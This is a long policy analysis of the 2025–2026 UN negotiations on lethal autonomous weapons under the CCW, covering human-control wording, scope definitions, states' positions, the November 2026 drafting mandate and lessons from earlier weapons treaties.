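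The first was a prohibition, numbered 35 bis, on autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the standard definition of an anti-personnel mine, so military lawyers would know how to read it. It covers both design and use, so an army could not evade it by building a drone to target vehicles and then loading a profile of a man with a rifle.

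The second would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, as the ICRC's position paper had urged. The December draft had used the looser phrase "military objects". The ICRC placed this restriction among the measures on human control. That made sense, but the restriction would then have been only as binding as the other measures, and delegations could not agree on how binding those should be, so a separate prohibition would have been safer.

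The ICRC repeated its request on military objectives on 1 September. When the chair went through his changes two days later, he announced neither addition. The first addition would in practice have required approval for attacks on people, so such a requirement had been proposed in writing during the final session, and the chair did not take it up.

### Which weapons the text covers

The rules on human control apply only to weapons that fit the Group's working definition, which it calls a "characterisation". The characterisation changed too, and some of the changes affect the human role.

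In November 2024 the group's draft definition covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A year later, it covered only systems that could identify, select and engage a target. Suppose a human scout identifies a column as hostile, and a munition then picks one vehicle and strikes it. The first version covered the munition because it selected and engaged the target. Under the second, its owner could argue that the munition was not covered because a person had identified the target.

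The December 2025 draft excluded weapons if an operator intervened "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identification, selection and engagement. By the summer the chair had shortened this, and Sari (2026) quotes a version that refers only to intervention "by a human operating the system". The adopted paragraph 25 is very similar. The shorter wording makes it less clear what the person must intervene in, so a government might argue that an officer who switches a gun on has intervened. The word "capable" partly guards against this argument, because the gun would still be capable of finding and shooting its next target alone.

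The adopted text also added that the engagement must be one "that results in loss of life". On its own, this phrase might exclude a weapon that destroyed an empty lorry. But In den Bosch put on record that "is capable of" also governs the manner of engagement, so the text covers a weapon that could kill even when it does not.

Sari's doubts on EJIL:Talk! about where a networked weapon ends matter here too. Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiation, but does not regard the breadth of the text as a flaw in itself.

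Those questions would complicate any rule about operators. A radar might be in one country, an analyst in another and a missile battery in a third. If the analyst confirms that a track is hostile and the battery then fires without further human input, whether the analyst is "operating the system" depends on what counts as part of the system. If the answer can change from one shot to the next, the person who is supposed to exercise control can change too.

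There is also some tension within paragraph 25, because the chair's test depends on what the weapon can do, while the sentence on a "specific group of targets" depends on what the people planning the attack did. The same drone might be sent to attack any tank one day and a particular formation the next. It is an autonomous weapon on both days under the capability test, but the sentence on specific groups seems to exclude it on the second. The chair's instruction to read the two sentences "together and consistently" does not explain how.

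The characterisation excludes decision-support software that cannot release a weapon. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives the example of a computer-vision program that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them. The characterisation also excludes Maven when it proposes targets to a headquarters, and Lavender as the Israeli officers described it. It excludes a Ukrainian drone that follows a lorry its pilot has marked, unless the drone could have found a lorry by itself. It does cover a close-in naval gun.

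The provisions on automation bias, understandable controls and training apply only to autonomous weapons, so they do not cover an analyst who has 20 seconds to approve a name on a list. The law of war still applies to that analyst, but nothing in the Group's text improves the approval. An army could even take a weapon outside the text's scope by requiring someone to press an approval button before it fires, and then have that person press it routinely. An approval rule based on this characterisation would need to extend to weapons and software that already have a person in the loop.

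### Approval, supervision or limits set beforehand

A strict approval rule would forbid armed forces from using the ability that brings a weapon under the characterisation of autonomous weapons. A state could own a drone that can choose its own targets, but a person would have to approve each one.

The December 2025 draft, with its longer list of measures, can be tested on an example attack. A commander sends a reusable drone with four small bombs to search a square five kilometres on each side for up to two hours. The drone may attack only tanks, cannot change these settings, and will destroy itself if it is still flying when the time runs out. Before launch, the commander considers what civilians might be nearby and concludes that the attack will be lawful. After launch, the crew closes the laptop and drives away.

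This attack would appear to satisfy every measure on the list. It has a chain of command, a legal assessment and limits on the mission, and self-destruction counts because the draft offered it as an alternative to deactivation by a person. But once the crew leaves, nobody approves or watches any of the four attacks, so no human is in the loop.

The text under debate in September 2026 was looser still, because it dropped both the limit on engagements and the restriction to military objects. With no limit on engagements, the commander could send a larger drone with twenty bombs. The drone could also look for the pick-up trucks that a local militia uses, provided the commander concluded that it could tell them from the farmers' trucks. The general rule of distinction would still apply, but the text no longer had a specific safeguard against mistaking a farmer's truck for a militia's.

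The clauses therefore combine limits set in advance with a judgement made in advance. They contain some of what supervision needs, chiefly the ability to deactivate the weapon. But the ICRC told delegates that the clauses on limiting effects and on deactivation require only that a user "can" do these things, not that the user does them. The deactivation clause thus does not require anyone to monitor the weapon while it operates.

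The final evening's negotiations probably did not change this. The adopted elements could not require more than the most reluctant governments would accept, and several of those governments had spent the week resisting duties much weaker than approval or continuous supervision. Turkey's statement on the final draft, which no delegation answered in the open meeting, supports the same conclusion.

The limit on engagements deserves more attention than it got. Norway described it as a cap on what the weapon may do before it needs "some kind of reauthorization", which would bring a person back in at intervals. With a cap of one, the drone with four bombs would need reauthorization after each attack. This comes close to an approval rule and would probably be easier to negotiate, since states could bargain over the number. But the person renewing the permission might not see the next target. A cap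 on each drone would also not restrict drones that explode on impact, because each makes only one attack anyway. Twenty of them could carry out twenty attacks that nobody had approved, so the cap would have to cover the whole group.

The flexible wording can also support human approval. The chair's draft had people consider the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon. A critic could argue that if a weapon's classifier confuses ambulances with army vans, only human approval of each target gives enough control in a crowded town. The text does not exclude that conclusion, and a government could adopt it as national policy. But no outside body decides what a context requires, so a commander could apply the same wording and conclude that a time limit is enough.

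### Turkey's reading

In the statement denying that the elements created new legal obligations, Turkey also said that wherever they use the word "must", it would understand them to reflect each state's existing obligations. It did not accept that they described settled customary law, and it called the text a "technical reference".

According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. The chair agreed to put the statement on record.

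Turkey's understanding does not bind other states, and their silence did not mean they agreed. But its position on constant control was largely uncontroversial. Norway had offered almost the same disclaimer in its proposal for a stronger paragraph, Pakistan had supported it, and China wanted to keep it. These governments disagreed about what should replace constant control. Norway and Pakistan wanted the ability to act on a new judgement when circumstances changed, while Turkey named no replacement.

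The more consequential part of the statement concerned the clause on mission parameters, by then paragraph 36(d). Turkey understood it to permit any autonomous function within parameters that a person had authorised earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is fairly harmless, but self-protection could mean shooting back as well as dodging a missile. If a commander had authorised a ground robot to defend itself, the robot might fire at a frightened villager who pointed a hunting rifle at it, hours after the last human decision.

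## States' positions and the November 2026 decision

In September, Turkey put its own interpretation of the elements on record instead of blocking them, and other governments did much the same less formally. The preparatory committee for the review conference met the following week, and almost every delegation praised the text. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, shows that the delegations disagreed widely about what the Group should do next.

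### The states that want a treaty

Austria wanted the parties to adopt a negotiation mandate in November and finish a protocol. Its delegate said humans must always remain in control, and worried that without common rules each government would interpret the law for itself. Austria was also the most openly annoyed about the text, complaining that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It said another round of discussion would not settle what the Group had failed to settle in its final week.

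Brazil also asked for a legally binding protocol. It regretted that the adopted elements no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, and that the prohibitions had become vaguer. Mexico had wanted a clearer definition of human judgement and control, but it concluded that if states could list their disagreements, they had already identified what needed regulating and could start negotiating over it.

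Panama, the most impatient state, doubted that a Group repeating the same discussions was worth the expense. It proposed limiting any mandate like the last one to five days of meetings a year, half the previous number. Cuba asked for meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life cycle. New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would give states common obligations and a lasting framework.

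Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol at the November conference, according to the legal news service Jurist. They and their supporters agreed more on the protocol's legal form than on its contents. None of the September statements in favour of a treaty included a call for a person to approve each attack, and their wording on human control ranged from Austria's "always" to Mexico's request for a better definition.

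The legal form of the rule and its strictness are separate questions. States could write "control and human judgement" into a binding protocol and still let a commander launch a drone without supervising it afterwards. They could also put a strict approval rule into a non-binding declaration. Supporters of a treaty have spent most of their effort on legal form, which makes sense if they expect to strengthen the rule during negotiations but would be a mistake if they had to accept a weaker rule to get a binding text.

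### The states in the middle

France told the committee that the new mandate could be to negotiate a future instrument, but added that views differed and that it would work with anyone on a mandate that could get consensus. Germany wanted to advance the work on "a meaningful instrument", and Britain wanted a mandate that built on the report and could command broad support. None of the three made a binding treaty a condition, so all of them could start work on a text before settling its legal status.

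Switzerland shared Austria's goal of a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political parts. A short binding protocol might contain the prohibitions, while a longer political declaration covered training, testing and the design of controls. This would suit the human-control measures fairly well, because several of them depend on technology that changes faster than a treaty can. However, reluctant states might push everything concrete into the declaration.

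Several Asian governments cared most about who would take part. Singapore said that many see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but that one adopted too early would hardly be effective without the states that build and operate these weapons. South Korea and Japan also stressed the need to keep the major powers in the process.

Singapore's argument is strong against a rule meant to restrain the best-equipped armed forces. It is weaker against treaties in general that those forces' governments don't join, because a treaty would still bind its parties, and many countries buy drones rather than develop them. If 70 buyer countries adopted an approval rule, manufacturers would have a reason to offer a version with an approval step.

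### The powers that resist new law

At the September meeting, the United States said that, whatever the mandate's wording, the Group would need several years, more sessions each year and subgroups for particular legal and technical problems. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. It did not argue against a treaty at that meeting, but Jurist reported that by November it favoured non-binding norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.

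The experts do have unfinished work, although a critic could call the request for more of it a way to postpone a decision. The American delegate named two gaps: how existing rules apply to these weapons, and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. France, which is much more open to negotiations, also named the review of modified systems, along with limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, testing standards and practical accountability. The request would look more like delay if the United States refused to put agreed answers into any common text.

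Russia argues that international humanitarian law already applies in full, that nobody has shown convincingly that further restrictions are needed, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It also told the committee that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide the "specific forms and methods". It wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion.

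The second half of that position largely negates the first. Suppose a Russian officer sets a search area for a V2U, a drone that reportedly chooses its own targets. Russia could say that setting the area was its chosen form of human control. Ukraine could object that nobody controlled the strike, but the Russian formula sets no common minimum that Ukraine could cite.

China is harder to place. In 2018 it said that it favoured a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. Its papers to the Group then listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

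- enough explosive or other force to kill
- no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate effects
- an ability to learn and to expand its functions beyond what people expected

If a weapon must have all five, a ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. A drone that hunts for tanks on its own, but has an off switch and fixed software, lacks two of the five. China could therefore support a treaty and give up very little. At the September meeting it said only that it supported developing rules within the Convention and wanted a mutually acceptable mandate.

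India wanted the review conference to endorse the elements and the Group to keep deliberating, with time set aside for states to compare how they apply the elements at home. It opposed stigmatising the technology and said that states face "different security realities". It did not say what these were, but India has disputed borders with China and Pakistan, both nuclear powers with large drone programmes, which gives it a reason to avoid limits that either neighbour might ignore.

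Israel wants the measures on human control to be optional, and Turkey opposes a binding instrument, for related reasons. Both countries export drones and fight with them, so a new rule could reduce their sales and limit their freedom of action.

### Counting the supporters

Support has increased, but the figures campaigners cite to show rapid growth, 42 states in September 2025 and 98 in November 2026, measure different things.

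The first series concerns the chair's rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces the series from a joint statement that Brazil read out for 42 countries in September 2025. These countries considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, but did not say that the instrument had to be binding. A working paper repeated the statement for 44 states that November. In total, 46 states signed at least one of the two documents.

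In March 2026, 41 countries expressed the same view, 26 of them for the first time, which brought the total to 72. Four more joined in September, when 47 countries supported an updated statement, bringing the total to 76. Of these, 70 are parties to the Convention, about 55 percent of its 128 parties.

Part of the increase in March came from a statement by the African Group. A group statement counts for each member, including governments that sent nobody to speak. This is normal diplomatic practice, but a group statement shows less about how hard a state will push than its own statement would.

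The text also changed after most of these states had endorsed it. According to Automated Decision Research, they were referring to versions under discussion between May 2025 and the opening of the last session on 31 August. The elements that the Group adopted on 4 September were weaker. Nobody had asked all 76 states again, but the elements probably still had their support, since Brazil, Colombia and Cuba still called them a sufficient foundation.

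| Count | When | What a state had to support |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | September 2025 | Negotiating an instrument of any kind from the rolling text |
| 46 | End of 2025 | The same |
| 72 | March 2026 | The same |
| 76 | September 2026 | The same, 70 of them parties to the Convention |
| 130 | Since monitoring began | A binding instrument in general, in any forum |
| 98 | November 2026 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |

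The figure of 98 dates from the middle of the review conference. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, describes them all as supporters, while Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. Jurist's looser description could include a government like France's, which would accept a treaty but does not insist on one. The figure of 130 accumulates statements made over many years and in other places, so the drop to 98 does not mean that 32 states changed their minds.

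All these counts come from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. It publishes its lists of states, so governments can dispute how they are classified. A simple total also gives Panama the same weight as the United States, although the opponents are concentrated among the states that speak most. Russia spoke more than any other country at the formal meetings in March. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often there, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

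### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote over any state's objection. Its disarmament committee, in which every UN member has a seat, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023, and the full Assembly then votes again. Austria led these resolutions, which are not legally binding.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
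|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

These majorities are much larger than any count of states that support a treaty, because the resolutions required less of states. In 2023 states asked the Secretary-General to collect their views and write a report. In 2024 they arranged informal consultations in New York. The United States voted for both resolutions while opposing a treaty, so a vote in favour is poor evidence that a government would accept a binding rule.

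In 2025 the text called on the parties to the CCW to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the United States voted against it. The text had become more demanding, and the new US administration was more hostile to international commitments on AI, so the vote alone does not show which mattered more. Israel moved from abstaining to voting against.

India's vote in 2023 was more about the forum than about human control. India objected to a second process outside the Convention, and told the preparatory committee in 2026 that states should avoid "parallel mandates". Russia likewise called discussion elsewhere counterproductive. Either government can veto a decision under the Convention in Geneva, but not in the General Assembly in New York.

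### The mandates on offer

The parties had to decide something in November because the Group's mandate was running out. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and the president of the ICRC had called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026, but meeting that deadline had become impossible well before the conference. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March (*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*) that the most the Group could produce by September was a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations.

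The two leaders renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026 and said the Group's work formed "an ideal basis" for negotiating. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric again called for a legally binding instrument, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had circulated a paper setting out the options, from continuing the old mandate to opening negotiations. The proposals in the September statements fall roughly into five groups.

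| Proposal for the Group | Who favoured it in September |
|---|---|
| Negotiate a binding protocol | Austria, Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand, Panama |
| Negotiate an instrument and leave room on its status | Colombia, Mexico, and France if others agreed |
| Do more detailed legal and technical work over several years | United States, with Singapore open to the idea |
| Continue deliberating and compare national practice | India |
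| Remain a forum for discussion | Russia |

The first and last proposals were incompatible. Brazil had said that merely continuing the discussions was "not an acceptable outcome", and Russia saw no case for new restrictions. The middle three were similar in practice, because the Group would have worked on the same paragraphs under each. They differed mainly in what the parties would call the work and whether it had to produce a result.

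### Five days in Geneva

The conference opened on Monday 16 November under Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador for disarmament. Elmer Schialer Salcedo, Peru's ambassador, chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons.

In the first dispute, Russia demanded a change to the rules of procedure that would stop observers such as the European Union from speaking, according to WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026), a report in a Swiss weekly. The EU is not a party to the Convention, although its member states are. The ICRC, which had proposed detailed wording on human control, is also an observer, so the change could have affected the substance of the talks as well as the procedure.

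The parties adopt their rules by consensus, so the conference could not outvote Russia. From Tuesday the delegates discussed autonomous weapons in closed informal meetings. This let the talks go ahead, but meant there would be no public record like the one from the GGE's last week. Outsiders know the positions at the conference from diplomats and journalists, and cannot check which delegation asked for which change.

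The eventual compromise was already circulating on Monday evening. At a reception in the Palais des Nations, Reto Wollenmann, who advises the Swiss foreign ministry on AI and international security, showed a Peruvian colleague a paragraph. According to WOZ, it would open the way to negotiations and let states decide later whether the agreement would be legally or politically binding. The Peruvian nodded, and Wollenmann went to test it with the Americans and the Russians.

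Delegations spent the rest of the week on whether to begin official negotiations on a binding treaty, and how quickly. Some would not accept the word "negotiate". Thöni told AFP that the delegations settled on "elaborate", The New Indian Express reported. The talks ran past their Friday deadline and ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November.

### What the parties decided

The parties gave the GGE a mandate to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems in 2027 and 2028. They put off the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. According to Jurist, the Group is to recommend one or the other, and the parties will then decide. The Group will continue to work by consensus.

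Under the 2023 mandate, the Group could finish its job by agreeing a list of paragraphs that committed nobody to a next step. It now has to produce the instrument itself. This is a modest change. A government can still oppose making the text binding, but it will find it harder to argue that the Group should not be drafting an instrument.

"Elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate" mainly because it creates less expectation of a deal. When governments open negotiations, they usually send delegates with authority to bargain and accept that a deal is the aim. A state that has only agreed to elaborate a text can say it never promised to conclude anything. The drafting may look much the same either way, since delegates will propose and trade wording and bracket what they cannot accept. The Swiss foreign ministry even called the coming work negotiations when it explained that the legal form would be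 settled at the end, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026).

Leaving the form until last lets delegates discuss whether a drone needs a time limit without first settling whether a court could enforce one, and a cautious government may accept firmer wording while a declaration is still possible. But the same uncertainty can make everyone draft defensively. The United States and Israel will presumably examine each "must" as though it might become law, while Austria and Brazil will resist every concession for the same reason. The argument over "shall" and "should" in September suggests that defensive drafting is more likely.

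Time is also short. At its previous pace of ten meeting days a year, the Group would have 20 days to turn the elements into an instrument, restore whatever the treaty supporters want back and recommend a legal form. The extra sessions the United States has requested would help, whatever its motive.

### How the participants judged it

Thöni called the result a significant step forward. He told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons the law of war can forbid and which it can regulate. The Swiss foreign ministry said progress remained possible despite geopolitical tensions, though it admitted most of the work lay ahead. It said the consensus rule had prevented the parties from agreeing straight away on the binding mandate that most of them had requested (Corriere del Ticino).

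The ICRC (2026) was blunter, regretting that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. The title of its statement also refers to the failure to launch negotiations.

Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". In August, its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had said that states must mandate negotiations on a legal instrument, and by that standard the mandate fell short. The coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found the outcome disappointing for the same reason.

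These verdicts differ mostly because the speakers compared the result with different alternatives. Thöni had to avoid a conference that ended with no mandate, which was a serious possibility after the first day. The ICRC and the campaigners compared the result with what about a hundred states had asked for. The decision changed nothing on human approval, because the parties did not instruct the Group to include any particular form of control.

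### What one state can block

News reports blamed a few governments for the compromise. Ziegler reproduces a Swiss account that names the United States among the opponents of a specific negotiating mandate, Jurist names the United States and Russia, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel. Other governments may also have been opposed, because under consensus a government that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet as long as another objects. If the United States dropped its opposition to a treaty, India or Turkey might have to state theirs more openly.

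Consensus is difficult even when most opponents are flexible, because all of them must accept the same text. Suppose that each of the eight frequent speakers that did not support a binding instrument in March has an 80 percent chance of accepting some compromise. If they decided independently, all eight would accept it only about 17 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, the chance would still be only 43 percent. In practice, governments watch one another and few like to block alone, so the odds are probably better once the largest opponents agree. The odds are worse if two of the largest opponents support each other in blocking.

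Until the end of 2028, a single party can also use the rule to stop the Group from adopting a paragraph, the whole instrument or a recommendation on its legal form. If the Group agrees, a party can still object when the parties themselves consider the text.

States that want a treaty also have a veto. Austria or Brazil could have rejected the compromise in November and let the Group's mandate expire. They accepted it, presumably because losing the forum seemed worse than a weak mandate. Russia and the United States had less to fear from a breakdown, since without an agreement their armed forces would continue under existing law. Being better able to tolerate failure usually helps a side get more of what it wants in such negotiations.

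The main threat treaty supporters can make is to negotiate elsewhere. Brazil hinted at this when it told the preparatory committee that regulation "cannot be indefinitely postponed". The threat gives supporters some leverage because Russia and India clearly want to keep the subject in Geneva. But supporters disagree about using it. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks, saying rival forums would deepen the divisions.

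Panama raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the Convention, under which a party can propose a new protocol and the UN must convene a conference to consider it if a majority agrees. A majority is 65 parties, and 70 have endorsed negotiations in some form, so those 70 could force a conference to meet. Adopting a protocol there would still require consensus, because Article 8 says new protocols must be adopted in the same manner as the Convention itself, which was adopted by consensus. The main use of Article 8 would probably be to make opponents refuse in public.

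### The wording each power could accept

The human-control wording that the leading military powers have accepted or proposed is a better guide to what the Group might agree than their views on a treaty. In September none of them blocked a paragraph that Italy described to the preparatory committee as recognising human judgement and control exercised "directly or indirectly". The clause that Sri Lanka had called a loophole therefore seems to have survived.

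| State | Wording it could accept | What an army could still do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Control and human judgement, with ways to intervene where feasible | Launch a weapon that nobody can supervise, if supervision is not feasible |
| Russia | Human control, in forms that each state chooses | Treat almost any preparation as control |
| China | Human control as the core of the text, with looser practical limits | Use a self-targeting weapon that somebody could switch off |
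| India | The adopted elements, which it called carefully balanced | Decide nationally how to apply them |
| Britain | Control that includes testing and limits set in advance | Leave the weapon unwatched within those limits |
| France | Human control over the system, within a framework people have set | Delegate target selection inside the framework |
| Israel | Use that complies with existing law, with optional measures | Omit any measure it considers inappropriate |
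| Turkey | Control and human judgement, as a restatement of existing law | Let a weapon defend itself within authorised settings |

None of these positions includes a duty to approve each attack, and only the American one includes much resembling supervision. Governments can also accept a phrase more easily in a non-binding report than in a treaty. The elements have no legal force, as Panama reminded the committee, and this was presumably one reason why eight such different governments could accept them.

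Russia will accept the words "human control" if the text does not specify what they require. The United States dislikes those words but has proposed specific steps for redirecting or cancelling an engagement, and it told the committee in September that the Group should work out "what specific measures states should implement". A drafter who wanted practical protection might therefore do better to concede the phrase and press the United States on the measures, especially on how an army decides that supervision is not feasible.

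Russia would then be the harder state to satisfy, because any common list of compulsory measures would take away its choice of method. Russia and Israel might each accept a list from which each state selects. One government could then choose human approval for attacks near towns while another chose a two-hour time limit for the same kind of attack, and both would comply with the text.

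## Earlier weapons treaties: reaching agreement and checking compliance

In earlier negotiations, governments had to choose between a loose text that everyone would accept and a stricter one that some would refuse. The first five negotiations in the table took place under the CCW, where any party can block a decision, and the other three took place outside it.

| Negotiation | Time taken | Military value of the weapon | Who resisted | Outcome |
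|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (Protocol IV) | 1986 to 1995 | Small, and untested in battle | The United States, until six weeks before the end | Ban on use and transfer, which the United States, Russia and China later joined |
| Mines (amended Protocol II) | 1993 to 1996 | High | China, Russia, India and Pakistan, over costly technical standards | Limits on use, which all four and the United States accepted |
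| Explosive remnants of war (Protocol V) | 2001 to 2003 | None at stake | Nobody strongly enough to block it | Duty to clear up after fighting, which the United States, Russia, China and India joined |
| Anti-vehicle mines | 2001 to 2006 | High, as a cheap barrier to tanks | Belarus, China, Cuba, Pakistan, Russia | No protocol, but 25 states made a voluntary pledge |
| Cluster munitions in the CCW | 2007 to 2011 | High for the states that make them | About 50 states that wanted stricter rules | No protocol |
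| Anti-personnel mines (Ottawa treaty) | 14 months | Moderate | The United States, which wanted exceptions | Full ban, with 166 parties at its peak but not the United States, Russia or China |
| Cluster munitions (Oslo treaty) | 2006 to 2008 | High for the states that make them | The United States and Russia, from outside | Ban on most types, without the main producers |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 2006 to 2013 | Exporters could keep selling | Iran, North Korea, Syria | Adopted by vote, and China joined in 2020 |

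The talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have already lasted longer than any of these, but slow talks can still succeed. Sweden and Switzerland first proposed banning the use of lasers against people in 1986. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an ICRC lawyer's account of the negotiations, explains that most governments ignored the idea because they thought such weapons were science fiction. They began negotiating in earnest in January 1995 and needed only nine months to reach agreement.

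### What armies had to give up

The results depended more on what armies had to give up. Protocol V was easy to agree on because it bans no weapon, so no army had to change its arsenal. It requires parties to clear unexploded munitions after fighting ends.

The amended protocol on mines required more but let armies keep their mines. Anti-personnel mines must contain enough metal for standard equipment to detect them, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, and the protocol sets standards for self-destruction. Campaigners complained that diplomats had made "smart" mines respectable and, as Global Policy Forum reported, that the 10 percent failure rate allowed for self-destruction was too high, although the protocol also required a backup that would leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after four months. Russia and China attached their own interpretations when they accepted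 the text, much as Turkey did with the GGE's elements in 2026.

The United States was the main advocate of new rules on anti-vehicle mines. In 2001, it and Denmark proposed that armies should not use mines outside marked perimeters if the mines were undetectable or could not switch themselves off. Twenty-nine other states co-sponsored the proposal. Opponents still refused in 2006, Boese reports in *Cluster Munition, Anti-Vehicle Mine Limits Sought*. Pakistan said it needed long-lasting, undetectable mines for its security, China objected to the cost and difficulty of changing its own, and Russia said nobody had shown a serious humanitarian threat. Support from the strongest military power was therefore not enough to secure agreement. The subject was still on the CCW's agenda in 2017, as Ireland (2017) noted in a statement to that year's meeting.

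According to Article 36, states never agreed on how much harm anti-vehicle mines did, how useful the undetectable ones were or whether the proposed rules would help. They disagree about the same three things with autonomous weapons, which are at least as valuable to an army. These weapons cope with jamming, need fewer people and, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, can cost little to lose. In military value, frontline drones are much closer to anti-vehicle mines, on which talks failed, than to the lasers that states banned.

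States sometimes agree to restrict weapons of high military value. Many armies had anti-personnel mines in 1997, yet that December 121 governments signed the Ottawa treaty to ban them. Most of those governments, however, did not expect to be invaded. A weapon becomes more valuable to a state as the threat to it grows, and some of the states that felt most threatened after 2022 have since left the treaty.

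### The laser ban as a model

Campaigners often cite Protocol IV because states banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates, compared blinding lasers with autonomous weapons in detail. One of its better arguments was that the expected spread of blinding lasers helped persuade rich countries' armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had them. Experts in 1991 expected those countries to have the lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. The argument is now somewhat weaker for autonomous weapons, because cheap armed drones have already spread and an army that gives up autonomy first may suffer for it.

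In January 1995 the United States was the only delegation to oppose any protocol on blinding lasers. That spring a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. These products convinced doubtful governments that the weapons were real and would spread. Human Rights Watch published its research on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary in July. On 1 September the Pentagon announced its support for a ban, reversing a policy that Arkin (1995) traced back 22 years in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

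The Pentagon could do this because it would keep the lasers it relied on to find ranges and guide bombs. Article 1 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, even if that is only "one of their combat functions". Article 2 requires states using any other laser system to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid blinding anyone.

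Negotiators could copy that structure. One article could require human approval for attacks on people, and another could require feasible precautions, including supervision, when autonomous weapons attack objects. The United States has already proposed measures "to the extent feasible" in the GGE, so the second article would use familiar language. In 1995, Britain and the United States worried that soldiers might face war-crimes charges for blinding someone by accident, so negotiators placed the duty on states. Requiring states to build, test and staff an approval step could address the same worry about operators.

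The comparison with the blinding laser ban fails because the ban covered a separate product, which an army could cancel and still fight in almost the same way as before. The US Army stopped its blinding laser programme in October 1995. An approval rule would restrict one way of using drones that armies will buy anyway. The United States and China are also competing in military AI as they never did over blinding lasers.

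### A weaker text or missing powers

The cluster munitions talks are the best guide to the choice between a broad agreement and a strict one. By 2011 many states had joined the Oslo treaty, which bans most of these weapons, but the largest producers had not. States in the CCW were considering a weaker protocol for those producers. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones, with a grace period of up to 12 years for those that did not meet the standard. According to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave the draft at least tacit support, and the United States backed it strongly.

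France, already bound by the Oslo treaty, also argued for the protocol. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) reports the French ambassador's estimate that the protocol would affect four to five times as many stockpiled weapons as the Oslo treaty alone. The United States said the 1980 cut-off would cover more than two million of its own weapons. The French ambassador also argued that regulating something does not make it legitimate, just as a limit on emissions does not make pollution below the limit good. Australia thought the two agreements could coexist while more states gradually moved to the stricter one.

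Costa Rica, speaking for 50 states, rejected the text because it would let producers keep making weapons known to cause unacceptable harm. Norway pointed to findings that 90 percent of the victims were civilians, regardless of when the weapon was made. Another diplomat doubted that anyone still intended to use the oldest munitions, in which case destroying them would save few lives. American policy already met or exceeded the draft's requirements, according to Arms Control Today, so the protocol would mostly have turned existing US practice into law.

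The Irish government took a position in between. It told parliament in February 2012 that it had seen value in binding the states that could not yet join the Oslo treaty, provided the new instrument was compatible with that treaty. Hours before the talks ended, the United States tried to address the complaint about legitimacy by deleting the provisions on use, so that nobody could read the protocol as permission to use the weapons. The 50 states replied that a protocol with no rules on use had no humanitarian value.

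Later events strengthened the French case somewhat. After the protocol talks failed, the United States said it would continue its voluntary policy of ending the use of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent after 2018. The Pentagon dropped that deadline in 2017, and in 2023 the United States began sending older cluster shells to Ukraine. A treaty obligation would have been harder to abandon than a policy memorandum, though a protocol might not have prevented those transfers, since many of the shells were made after 1980.

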